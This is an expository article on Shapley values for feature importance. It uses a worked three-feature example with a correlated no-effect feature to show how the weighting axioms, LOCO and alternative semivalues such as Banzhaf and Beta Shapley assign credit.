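# Changing the Shapley weights for feature importance

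## What a Shapley value averages: features, submodels and weights

Feature importance is the branch of statistics and machine learning that studies how much each input of a prediction model matters. Statisticians call the inputs features or covariates, and they call the quantity being predicted the outcome. For example, a hospital might predict a patient's length of stay from age, blood pressure and a dozen laboratory values. It will then want to know which of these features the prediction depends on, perhaps to save the cost of useless measurements or to check that the model doesn't use a feature it shouldn't.

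Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) argue in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that the right definition of feature importance depends on the purpose. Someone choosing which features to collect should treat shared information as redundant, while someone interpreting a model may want to give some credit to every feature that carries a signal.

The Shapley value is one of the most popular scores for feature importance. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, devised it in the early 1950s for cooperative game theory, where players earn a payoff together and need a rule for dividing it. In the statistical version, the players are features and the payoff is predictive accuracy. A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much adding that feature improves each smaller model that the other features could form. Both the formula and its usual weights come from game theory.

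### Two choices that come before the weights

Global importance concerns accuracy over a whole population, while local attribution divides a single prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, among that patient's feature values. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sorted 26 existing methods by choices of this kind. Some methods of each type use Shapley averages. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, explains single predictions, whereas SAGE and SPVIM score features over a dataset. The averaging is the same, but a global score usually measures accuracy gained, while a local score measures how a feature value shifts the prediction and can be negative, for example if a patient's low blood pressure lowers it.

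Most models cannot run with an input missing, so one also has to decide how to remove a feature. One option is to refit, which means training a new model on the remaining features. Another is to keep one fixed model and average its output over values that the missing features might have taken. Covert and colleagues classify SPVIM as refitting and SHAP and SAGE as averaging. Conditional averaging uses the values that the missing features tend to take given the values of the remaining ones, while marginal averaging uses all the values they take in the population, regardless of the remaining features. If the fixed model is the true regression function (the mean outcome at every setting of the features), conditional averaging and ideal refitting produce the same predictions. Marginal averaging may produce different predictions, and the difference can be large when features are correlated.

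### Submodels, contexts and gains

Write d for the number of features and S for any subset of them. The submodel S is the model that uses only the features in S, whichever way one has removed the others. There are 2^d submodels, counting the empty one, which predicts the same average outcome for everybody. A value function v(S) attaches to each submodel a number for how good it is. One common choice is the variance of the outcome that the submodel explains:

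v(S) = Var( E[Y | X_S] )

Here Y is the outcome, X_S denotes the features in S, and E[Y | X_S] predicts Y from those features with the smallest possible mean squared error. The empty submodel has value 0 because its prediction is constant.

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, divide this quantity by the total variance of Y, so the scores sum to one. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, a preprint that *Statistical Science* published in 2024, use the prediction error as the value. This changes only the sign of the scores, because explained variance and mean squared error add up to the variance of Y, so a feature that raises one lowers the other by the same amount.

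A context for feature j is the set S of other features already in the model when j is added. The marginal contribution of j in that context is the gain v(S with j) − v(S). With d features, each feature has 2^(d−1) contexts, which is 4 for three features, 512 for ten, and more than 500 million for thirty. The gain can differ greatly between contexts, because a feature that predicts well alone may add nothing when a close substitute is already in the model.

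Scoring a feature takes the least computation when only one of these gains is used. LOCO, short for "leave out covariates", uses the gain in the largest context. It drops j from the full model, refits the rest and records the loss of accuracy, v(all features) − v(all features but j). Verdinelli and Wasserman value LOCO for its plain meaning, the increase in prediction error when the feature is removed. They also point out that every marginal contribution is itself a LOCO score, computed in the smaller model that contains S and j. The Shapley value is therefore a weighted average of LOCO scores over all the submodels that contain j.

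### The Shapley formula

In its subset form the Shapley value of feature j is

φ(j) = Σ [ s! (d − 1 − s)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all contexts S, s is the number of features in S, and s! is the factorial, s × (s − 1) × … × 1. Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule satisfies a particular set of four axioms, one of which, efficiency, requires the scores of all features to add up to the value of the full model.

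The factorial weight on a context of size s equals 1/d multiplied by one over the number of contexts of that size. This is the probability of drawing the context in two steps, first picking a size from 0 to d − 1 uniformly at random, then picking a context of that size uniformly at random. The Shapley value of j is the expected gain when j joins a context drawn this way. With ten features, the weights are as follows.

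| Size of context | Contexts of that size | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 9 | 1 | 1/10 |
| 1 or 8 | 9 | 1/90 |
| 2 or 7 | 36 | 1/360 |
| 3 or 6 | 84 | 1/840 |
| 4 or 5 | 126 | 1/1260 |

Each context size gets a tenth of the total weight, no matter how many contexts have that size. Only one context is empty, so a feature's gain on its own counts as much as its gains in all 126 contexts of size 4 combined. The empty context and the full set of nine other features are 2 of the 512 contexts, but together they get a fifth of the weight.

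The random-order form adds the features to the model one at a time, in a random order with all d! orders equally likely, and credits each feature with the gain when it enters. The Shapley value of j is its average credit over all orders. This agrees with the subset form. For a context S of s features, the features in S can be arranged ahead of j in s! ways and the remaining features behind it in (d − 1 − s)! ways, so the probability that exactly the features in S precede j is s!(d − 1 − s)!/d!, which is the weight in the subset formula. The size of S is uniformly distributed because j is equally likely to be in any of the d positions. Within any one order, each feature's gain is measured from the value reached by the previous feature, so the gains add up to the value of the full model, and therefore the Shapley values do too.

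### Three features, one of them without effect

Three features are enough to see what the weights do. Let

Y = 2A + C + noise

where A, B and C each have variance 1 and jointly follow a normal distribution. A and B have correlation 0.9, C is independent of both, and the noise is independent of all three. B does not appear in the equation. One can picture it as a cheap sensor that tracks A closely and has no influence on Y.

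B can still predict Y when A is absent. The best guess of A from B is 0.9B, so the best prediction of Y from B is 1.8B, which has variance 1.8² = 3.24. A alone explains 2² = 4. Once A is in the model B has nothing to add, and C, being independent, adds 1 to whatever is there. That gives the value of every submodel:

| Submodel | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 3.24 |
| C | 1 |
| A, B | 4 |
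| A, C | 5 |
| B, C | 4.24 |
| A, B, C | 5 |

A feature's gain in a context is the value with the feature minus the value without it. With three features, the Shapley weights on these gains are 1/3 for the empty context, 1/6 for each context of one other feature, and 1/3 for the context of both others.

| Context | Weight | Gain of A | Gain of B | Gain of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1/3 | 4 | 3.24 | 1 |
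| one other feature | 1/6 each | 0.76 after B, 4 after C | 0 after A, 3.24 after C | 1 after A, 1 after B |
| both others | 1/3 | 0.76 | 0 | 1 |
| **Shapley value** | | **2.38** | **1.62** | **1** |
| **LOCO** | | **0.76** | **0** | **1** |

The sum for A is 4/3 + 0.76/6 + 4/6 + 0.76/3 = 2.38. The sum for B is 3.24/3 + 0 + 3.24/6 + 0 = 1.62. C's gain is always 1, so its score would be 1 under any weights that sum to one. The three Shapley values add up to 5, the value of the full model. The LOCO scores are the gains in the row for "both others", and they add up to 1.76.

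Averaging over the orders in which features are added gives the same result faster. The position of C makes no difference. In half of all orders, A comes before B and is credited with 4, while B gets 0. In the other half, B comes before A and is credited with 3.24, and A gets the remaining 0.76.

### Credit for B

B scores 1.62 even though it has no effect on the outcome, which is more than C scores, and C does affect the outcome. A's score is lower by the same amount, because A would score 4 and B would score 0 if the two were uncorrelated. For a general correlation ρ, A scores 4 − 2ρ² and B scores 2ρ². B scores only 0.5 at ρ = 0.5, but it overtakes C once ρ passes about 0.71, and both A and B approach 2 as ρ approaches 1. Adding more substitutes reduces the credit further. Verdinelli and Wasserman describe a case in which a feature with coefficient β and variance 1 has d − 1 perfect copies,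 and it scores β²/d. With nine copies, A would score 0.4 instead of 4.

*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) works through nearly the same example, with Y = X1 + X2 and a third feature that has no effect but has correlation ρ with X1. The third feature receives ρ²/4 of the explained variance, about 20 per cent at ρ = 0.9, which the paper calls a serious issue for Shapley-based measures in general. More data would not remove this share, since it is a population value with no estimation error. In sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertain inputs affect a computer model's output, the phenomenon has the nickname "Shapley's joke". *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin and colleagues, 2022) calls the violated principle the exclusion property, which requires an input with a zero coefficient in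 a linear model to have zero importance.

Iooss and Prieur present the sharing as the point of the method, which allocates the joint contribution of correlated inputs to each of them. B does carry the signal, since it explains 3.24 of the 5 on its own, and it would be useful to anyone who lost access to A. Under the distinction Du and colleagues draw between interpretation and feature selection, a score for interpretation may well give B some credit, while a score for selecting features should give it none. B's Shapley value of 1.62 fits neither purpose well. B adds 0 to the full model and explains 3.24 alone, and the Shapley value is halfway between the two only because B comes before A in half of all orderings.

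Correlation also distorts LOCO. LOCO gives B a value of 0, as the exclusion property requires, but it gives A only 0.76, less than C, although A's coefficient is twice C's. In a linear model, LOCO is a feature's squared coefficient times the part of its variance that cannot be predicted from the other features, which for A is 4 × (1 − 0.81). This value approaches 0 as the correlation approaches 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman call such effects correlation distortion and find them in both LOCO and the Shapley value.

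The scores also depend on how features are removed. Keeping the true model 2A + C fixed and averaging over the marginal distribution of the removed features makes the submodel on B alone predict a constant. B then scores 0, and A gets its full 4. However, this average includes combinations of A and B that hardly ever occur, where a model estimated from data has little data to rely on. Verdinelli and Wasserman also warn of this bias.

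If we keep refitted submodels, we still have to choose the weights. A gains 4 in the two contexts without B and 0.76 in the two contexts with B, so any weighted average for A has the form 0.76 + 3.24p, where p is the total weight on the contexts without B. LOCO sets p to 0 and the Shapley weights set it to 1/2, though nothing in the regression problem itself favors 1/2. Likewise, B's score is 3.24 times the total weight on the contexts without A.

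Verdinelli and Wasserman propose keeping the average over submodels but choosing its weights to suit the purpose. For instance, the weights could favour contexts that predict well and are nearly independent of the feature, which should bring the score closer to what LOCO would be without the correlation. Verdinelli and Wasserman give one such formula as a proof of concept and write that changing the definition "opens up a wealth of possibilities that should be explored".

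## Why the weights are what they are, and whether feature importance needs them

Any change to the weights violates at least one of Shapley's four axioms, because the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies them all. Verdinelli and Wasserman discuss the axioms in the following form, with features in place of players.

| Axiom | In a game | In a model |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to what all the players earn together. | The scores add up to the value of the full model (5 in the three-feature example). |
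| Symmetry | Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share. | Two features that improve every submodel equally get the same score. |
| Dummy | A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. | A feature that improves no submodel scores 0. |
| Linearity | If the players pool the payoffs of two games, each player's share is the sum of his shares in the two. | If one adds two value functions, such as the variances explained in two outcomes, each feature's scores add up too. |

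### How efficiency fixes the weights

*Probabilistic values for games* (Weber, 1988) examines what each axiom contributes to the derivation of the Shapley value. Linearity makes a feature's score a weighted sum of the submodels' values v(S). The dummy axiom requires a score of 0 for any feature j that adds nothing, meaning that v(S with j) = v(S) for every S. This holds in all such cases only if v(S with j) and v(S) have opposite weights, so the score must be a weighted sum of marginal contributions. Symmetry then gives all contexts of the same size the same weight, whichever feature is being scored.

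That leaves one number to choose for each size. Write p_s for the weight on each context of s features, and add up the scores of all d features. The value of a particular submodel S, with s features, enters this sum in two ways. Each of the s features inside S has v(S) in its score with a plus sign, as the value reached when that feature joins the other s − 1, and the weight is p_(s−1). Each of the d − s features outside S has v(S) in its score with a minus sign, as the value before that feature joins, and the weight is p_s. In total, v(S) has the coefficient

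s · p_(s−1) − (d − s) · p_s

Efficiency requires the sum of the features' attributions to equal the value of the full model for every possible value function. In that sum, the coefficient of every submodel between the empty and the full one must therefore be 0, and the coefficient of the full model, d · p_(d−1), must be 1.

With three features, p_2 is therefore 1/3. Setting s = 2 gives 2 · p_1 = p_2, so p_1 is 1/6, and setting s = 1 gives p_0 = 2 · p_1, which is 1/3. These are the Shapley weights for A, B and C. For any d, the same steps down from p_(d−1) = 1/d give p_s = s!(d − 1 − s)!/d!. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses the same identity to prove that SHAP scores add up. Solving the identity for the weights shows that if they depend only on size, efficiency alone determines them. The argument uses no assumptions about prediction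 or correlation.

The result depends on requiring efficiency for every value function, including ones the analyst will never encounter. In the three-feature example, a weight of 1/4 on each of the four contexts gives A 2.38, B 1.62 and C 1, the same as the Shapley values. But equal weights fail when Y = A × B × C and the three features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. No single feature or pair predicts Y, so the full model has value 1 and every other submodel has value 0. Equal weights give each feature 1/4, which adds up to 3/4 instead of 1, whereas the Shapley weights give each feature 1/3.

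Without efficiency, many other weights that depend only on coalition size are possible. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) studied such rules, called semivalues, in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*. One can also keep efficiency and drop symmetry by giving some orders of entry more weight than others.

### How well the axioms fit features

Payoffs in money have to add up to the total because players can't take home more than they earned. Explained variance isn't paid out, and Verdinelli and Wasserman see no clear reason why feature importances should add up, particularly when features interact. Suppose Y = A × B, where A and B are independent and both have mean 0. Dropping either feature loses everything the model could predict, so a loss of 100 per cent for each describes the model correctly, but efficiency and symmetry together allow each feature only half.

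Verdinelli and Wasserman also object that the axioms refer to all submodels, although most submodels predict badly. In the three-feature example, half of A's weight falls on its gains over a constant prediction and over C alone, which explains 1 of the 5. Those two gains account for 2 of A's 2.38 points, yet nobody with all three features would use either submodel. The objection is weaker where features are sometimes missing, for instance in a hospital that often lacks a laboratory result. But such a hospital would want to weight each submodel by how often it has to use it, and the Shapley weights don't do that.

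Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, raise a related doubt about the averaging. Each marginal contribution addresses why one should use the model with S and j rather than the model with S alone. Research in the social sciences finds that people who want an explanation care about a few such contrasts and ignore the rest, so an average over all the contrasts may not address anything people want explained.

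The resulting number is also hard to interpret. Verdinelli and Wasserman ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature that scores ten times as much as another is ten times as important. The score has the units of the value function, here explained variance, but no single change to the model would raise or lower explained variance by that amount.

Kumar and colleagues' main mathematical criticism is of linearity, which they call additivity, a name that is easy to confuse with efficiency. They quote a game theory textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". To show what the axiom contributes, they consider a rule without it, which gives a dummy feature nothing and splits the value equally among the other features. In the three-feature example, each feature would get 5/3, whatever its coefficient.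 Shapley values do better on a linear model with independent features, where a feature's local gain in every context is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. But in a model that multiplies d independent features with mean 0, each feature's Shapley value is f(x)/d, where f(x) is the prediction, even if one feature's value is far larger than the others. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative for such models as the equal split is for linear ones.

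The example is sound, but its equal scores follow from symmetry and efficiency, without linearity. Every submodel except the full one has value 0, so the features are interchangeable. Other weights that depend only on submodel size would change the total but still leave the scores equal. Telling these features apart would require a different value function.

Linearity is no reason to prefer the Shapley weights, since any weights chosen in advance satisfy it. Weights computed from the submodels' accuracy generally violate it, because adding two value functions also changes the weights. This matters little for explained variance, because the variance explained in the sum of two outcomes generally differs from the sum of the two explained variances, so even the Shapley scores for two outcomes don't add up to the scores for their sum. The axiom is more useful for local attribution, because averaging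 two models averages their predictions.

Symmetry makes the scores depend on how one lists the features, which Kumar and colleagues show by adding an exact copy of a feature. If one adds a second sensor identical to B to the three-feature example, A comes before both sensors in only a third of all orders, and its score falls from 2.38 to 1.84. The two sensors get 1.08 each, together more than A, although the best prediction does not change. LOCO gives A a score of 0.76 with or without the second sensor. Kumar and colleagues imagine a fairness audit in which a sensitive feature has such a copy, so the result depends on whether the auditor counts the copy as a feature.

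Few people dispute the dummy axiom, but it rarely applies when features are correlated. B is not a dummy, because adding it gains 3.24 in both contexts without A. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, consider the axiom's condition too strict, because a feature without any effect fails to meet it whenever that feature is correlated with one that matters.

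### What adding up is good for

Efficiency makes each score a share of the explained variance. B's score of 1.62 is 32 per cent of it, A's share is 48 per cent and C's is 20 per cent. Applied researchers rely on this. *Factors predicting access to medications for opioid use disorder*, a study of treatment admissions, describes Shapley values as "not meaningful on their own" and reports each variable's importance out of 100 per cent. Dividing any non-negative scores by their sum also gives percentages. For LOCO these would be 43 per cent for A and 57 per cent for C, but the total would be 1.76, which is not the value of any submodel.

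Shares also let researchers compare groups of features. *Data-driven burst shape analysis for functional phenotyping of neuronal cultures* adds up the Shapley values of the traditional measurements and compares the total with that of a new set of measurements. Such totals depend on how finely one divides the features. In the model Y = A × B × C, A and B together get 2/3 of the value when entered separately, but 1/2 when entered as a single feature.

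Efficiency also sets the scale of the weights, since multiplying every weight by ten would not violate the other three axioms. But requiring the weights to sum to one would fix the scale too, and this weaker rule allows other choices of weights.

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, keep efficiency but see little value in the other axioms. They point out that the axioms govern only how one condenses the 2^d values into d scores, not the choice of value function, so in their view the axioms provide little justification for explaining a model this way. Their example is the model f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2 with two correlated standard normal features. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, with correlation 0.9, their formulas for conditional averaging give Shapley values of 1.45 and −1.35. A different value function that accounts for the correlation differently gives 1 and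 0, in line with the equation. Both pairs of scores come from the Shapley formula, so the axioms provide no basis for choosing between them.

Il Idrissi and colleagues value efficiency because it connects the scores to the quantity under study. They suspect that SHAP appeals to people mainly because it splits up a prediction, whatever the weights. They also consider the choice of weights less important than the choice of value function. That is hard to accept for correlated features, because B can score anything from 0 to 3.24 depending on the weights, even when the value function is fixed and the scores must add up to 5.

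### Rival axioms

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms of their own, written for regression:

- **A1, functional dependence.** A feature scores 0 if and only if the regression function doesn't depend on it.
- **A2, correlation free.** The score may depend on the distribution of the feature and on the joint distribution of the other features, but not on the relation between the two.
- **A3, linear agreement.** In a linear model the score is the squared coefficient.

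In the three-feature example, these axioms require 4 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The Shapley value violates A1 because B scores 1.62, and in general neither the Shapley value nor LOCO satisfies A2. Verdinelli and Wasserman correct LOCO for linear models by dividing it by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. For A, that is 0.76/0.19, which is 4. Outside linear models, this normalized LOCO may still be somewhat distorted by correlation, but it is the measure they recommend. Decorrelated LOCO, the value LOCO would take if the feature were independent of the others, can satisfy all three axioms but is harder to estimate.

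A3 is incompatible with efficiency. If Y = A + B + noise and the correlation is again 0.9, A3 gives each feature 1, but together they explain 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8. A3 also brings back the problem of scale, because a squared coefficient depends on the feature's unit. Measuring height in metres instead of centimetres multiplies it by 10,000, so one has to standardize the features first. Verdinelli and Wasserman concede that A3 is debatable and that dropping it would not change their main message.

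Size-only weights can't produce the scores 4 and 0. A scores 4 only if all its weight falls on contexts without B, and B scores 0 only if none of its weight falls on contexts without A. But size-only weights give A's contexts without B the same total weight as B's contexts without A. Weights that satisfy A1 to A3 in this example must therefore treat A and B differently.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues doubt that A2 is always desirable. They think the purpose of the score determines whether to discount a house's number of rooms and floor area for the information they share. They propose replacing A1 to A3 with a single "minimal axiom", which requires a feature to score 0 if and only if it is independent of the outcome given all the other features. This is equivalent to A1 when the noise is additive and independent. The two can differ when a feature changes the spread of the outcome but not its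 mean. Such a feature is unimportant under A1 but important under the minimal axiom.

LOCO satisfies the minimal axiom under standard assumptions about the noise, but the Shapley value of explained variance doesn't, as B's score shows. Reyero Lobo and colleagues found the same failure in simulations where an irrelevant feature had a correlation of 0.6 with the only relevant one.

The minimal axiom determines size-only weights on refitted submodels as fully as efficiency does, provided that no weight is negative. Suppose a context that lacks at least one feature besides j has positive weight. Then there are data in which the outcome depends only on a feature missing from that context, and j is correlated with the missing feature. Adding j to that context gives a positive gain, and no other context can cancel it, because more information never reduces explained variance. So j gets a positive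 score although it adds nothing to the full model. Avoiding this requires putting all the weight on the largest context, which gives LOCO. Efficiency requires the Shapley weights instead, so no size-only weights satisfy both axioms.

The minimal axiom also has a drawback. If two features are exact copies, each is redundant given the other, so both score 0 even if the outcome depends only on them. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assumption and suggest removing duplicates beforehand.

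### Does dropping efficiency escape the impossibility theorem?

Bilodeau and colleagues criticize efficiency in local attribution. They call a method complete if it satisfies efficiency for a single prediction, meaning that its scores for an input x add up to the prediction f(x) minus the average prediction over a reference distribution, the baseline. They call a method linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP with marginal averaging has both properties. If the model is smooth enough, so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from the baseline to x.

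Users often read such scores as information about what happens when a feature changes. One applied study of clinical trials concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this kind of inference as a statistical test between two possible behaviors of the model near x, for instance rising and falling in feature j. They prove that for any complete and linear method and any test based on its scores,

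specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the test's guaranteed rates of correct answers under the two behaviors, and a coin flip achieves equality. The theorem applies to neural networks and to any other class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions.

For example, with a single feature x = 0 and a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1, the models f(z) = z, f(z) = −z and f(z) = 0 all predict 0 at x and average 0 over the baseline. Any complete method therefore gives all three a score of 0, even though the first rises, the second falls and the third is flat. The general proof fixes the model's behavior near x and changes it further away until the average produces any desired score. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients sometimes did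 much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

Size-only weights other than Shapley's are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but its conclusion still holds if one forms the submodels by marginal averaging. Bilodeau and colleagues don't discuss other weights, but the result follows from their proof. Their counterexamples are sums of one-feature functions, and in such a model a feature's gain in every context is its function's value at x minus that function's average. In the pair of models behind the theorem, all these gains are 0. Every feature therefore scores 0 in both models, whether the weights depend on size, on the order of entry or on the data, and no test based on the scores can tell the models apart.

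This argument doesn't cover conditional averaging with correlated features, because a feature's gain then varies with the context even in an additive model. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold in that case but say it would need a different proof. The argument also doesn't apply to global scores such as explained variance, which describe a population rather than the model's behavior near one input.

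For questions about that local behavior, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many inputs near x. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model reacts to small changes in ten features, with no false alarms and more than 90 per cent sensitivity, if there is a known limit on how steep the model can be.

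## Weights that depend only on the size of the context

Dropping efficiency leaves a family of weightings called the semivalues. Dubey and colleagues define a semivalue as a linear, symmetric rule that meets two other conditions. If adding features never lowers the value, no score may be negative. If each feature adds a fixed amount in every context, its score must be that amount. Together, the four conditions mean that contexts of the same size get the same weight, no weight is negative, and the weights sum to one.

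One can calculate a semivalue in two steps. First average the gains of feature j over all contexts of size s, and call the result Δ_s(j). Then take a weighted mean of these averages:

score(j) = W_0 Δ_0(j) + W_1 Δ_1(j) + … + W_(d−1) Δ_(d−1)(j)

W_s is the total weight on contexts of size s, and each of these contexts gets an equal part of it. The Shapley value sets every W_s to 1/d. The averages in the three-feature example are as follows.

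| Size of context | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.24 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.38 | 1.62 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0 | 1 |

### Single sizes and equal weights

Putting all the weight on the empty context scores each feature by how well it predicts alone. In the example, this score is proportional to the feature's squared correlation with the outcome, which analysts often use to screen features. B scores 3.24, more than three times as much as C. Putting all the weight on the full context gives LOCO, where B scores 0.

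The Banzhaf value gives every context the same weight, 1/2^(d−1). John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, published it in 1965 as a measure of voting power. In a vote, it is the probability that a voter decides the outcome if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. Middle sizes get more of the total weight because far more contexts have those sizes. With ten features, the empty and the full context together get 0.4 per cent of the Banzhaf weight, compared with a fifth of the Shapley weight. With thirty features, about 98 per cent of the Banzhaf weight falls on contexts of 9 to 20 features.

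Banzhaf values have a property called 2-efficiency, which means that if two features are merged into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of the two original scores. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) mentions that this property may be useful when features interact. In the model Y = A × B × C with independent features, A and B have Banzhaf values of 1/4 each, and the merged pair has a value of 1/2. Shapley values lack this property, as seen earlier with the same model.

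The property covers only a single merger of two features, and Banzhaf values can be misleadingly small when a feature has many substitutes. If A has nine exact copies, its gain is 4 in the one context that contains no copy and 0 in every other. The Shapley value for A is then 0.4, as before, but the Banzhaf value is 4/512, or about 0.008. An analyst who enters ten versions of the same strong measurement could conclude that none of them matters.

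### Including each feature with probability q

The Banzhaf value is also the expected gain of a feature when a coin toss decides for each other feature whether the context includes it. Replacing the fair coin with one that includes each feature with probability q gives the weighted Banzhaf value. A particular context of size s then has weight

q^s (1 − q)^(d−1−s)

At q = 0, every context is empty, so the weighted Banzhaf value is the feature's contribution on its own. At q = 1, the context contains all the other features, so the value equals LOCO.

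The Shapley value averages these scores over all q from 0 to 1. If each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, all orders of arrival are equally likely, and when a feature arrives at time q, each of the others has already arrived with probability q. Averaging over the arrival time is therefore the same as averaging over the orders. Integrating the weight above over q also gives the Shapley weight, s!(d − 1 − s)!/d!.

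*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) draws q from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. In the paper's notation, Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to q^(β−1)(1 − q)^(α−1). A large α makes small values of q likely and so favours small contexts, while a large β favours large ones. The scores approach LOCO as β grows. Beta(1,1) is the uniform distribution, which gives the Shapley value.

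Statistics textbooks put these parameters in the opposite order. *A Theory of Dichotomous Valuation with Applications to Variable Selection* (Hu, 2020) derives the same weights with the textbook order, so Kwon and Zou's Beta(4,1) is Beta(1,4) in Hu's notation. The names below follow Kwon and Zou's order, in which the mean of q is β/(α + β), or 0.2 for Beta(4,1) and 0.8 for Beta(1,4).

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) plots the Shapley and Banzhaf weights for eight players. For eight features, the percentage of the total weight on each context size is as follows:

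| Weighting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta(4,1) | 36.4 | 25.5 | 17.0 | 10.6 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, q = 0.2 | 21.0 | 36.7 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 2.9 | 0.4 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| Shapley, or Beta(1,1) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Beta(2,2) | 6.7 | 11.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
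| Banzhaf | 0.8 | 5.5 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 10.6 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| LOCO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Beta(4,1) puts 62 per cent of its weight on contexts with at most one other feature, so it mostly measures what a feature would add to a very small model. Beta(1,4) puts the same share on contexts that lack at most one of the other features. It resembles LOCO but gives a feature some credit when its only substitute is missing from the context. The weighted Banzhaf value with q = 0.2 has the same average context size as Beta(4,1), 1.4 features, but its context sizes vary less. It gives the empty context 21 per cent of the weight, compared with 36 per cent under Beta(4,1), and gives almost none to contexts of five or more features.

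### Choosing q

Weber, who helped develop the theory of semivalues, relates the different methods of valuing a game to the players' perceptions of how coalitions form (*Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, 1979). Features have no perceptions, but the analyst may know which submodels will be used.

If each laboratory result at the hospital is available nine times out of ten, independently of the others, then q = 0.9 gives the average variance that a feature adds to the model the hospital can run. In the three-feature example, this is 1.08 for A, 0.32 for B and 1 for C. These numbers have a plain meaning, which the Shapley value lacks. But results often go missing together, for example when a laboratory loses a blood sample, and weights that depend only on the size of the context cannot represent that.

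Hu interprets q as the probability that a candidate variable belongs in the true model. Under this reading, both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value imply that half of the candidates belong there on average. Hu considers this highly unrealistic when there are many candidates and the model is small. For someone who expects about ten relevant genes among a thousand, q = 0.01 would be a more natural choice.

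Hu also proposes an "unbiased Shapley value", which balances the gain from variables inside the model against the loss from variables left out. This multiplies the weight at each q by 4q(1 − q). The result is two-thirds of the Beta(2,2) score, so the two rank features identically. Hu gives less weight to both extremes because very small models omit relevant variables and very large ones include irrelevant ones. In Hu's simulations, the new methods selected variables better than stepwise regression and the lasso. However, they were part of an algorithm that picks variables one at a time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

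For a fixed number of features, one can choose the W_s freely, without any q, for example by putting all the weight on contexts of exactly one other feature. But adding a column of random numbers to the data can then change the other features' scores. With only A and B as features, the one context of that size for A is B, and A scores 0.76. With the useless column added, A's score also includes its gain of 4 after that column, and the average rises to 2.38. An average over q avoids this, because the chance that B is present stays the same. Neyman, Dubey and Weber prove that every semivalue that covers games with any number of players is an average over some probability distribution of q.

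### Smaller gains in larger contexts

In the three-feature example, A's gain depends only on whether B is in the context. A gains 0.76 if B is present, which happens with probability q, and 4 otherwise, so it scores 4 − 3.24q. B scores 3.24(1 − q) and C always scores 1. These formulas are linear in q, so weightings with the same mean q give the same scores in this example.

| Weighting | Mean of q | A | B | C | Total |
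|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 0 | 4 | 3.24 | 1 | 8.24 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.2 | 3.35 | 2.59 | 1 | 6.94 |
| Shapley, Banzhaf, Beta(2,2) | 0.5 | 2.38 | 1.62 | 1 | 5 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.8 | 1.41 | 0.65 | 1 | 3.06 |
| LOCO | 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 1 | 1.76 |

The scores shrink as contexts grow because A and B carry much of the same information. Hu calls this diminishing marginality and expects it whenever candidate variables are correlated. The gain need not shrink for every variable and every submodel, so Hu defines diminishing marginality by the average gain at each context size, taken over all features and contexts of that size. In the example, that average falls from 2.75 in the empty context to 1.67 with one other feature and 0.59 with two.

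These three averages add up to 5, the value of the full model, because they are the average steps from the empty model to the full one. The Shapley value weights the steps equally, so its scores add up to 5 too. When gains diminish, moving weight to small contexts raises the total and moving it to large contexts lowers it. Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues with the same total for every value function are identical. Choosing the size weights therefore means choosing what the scores should add up to, and efficiency is one such choice.

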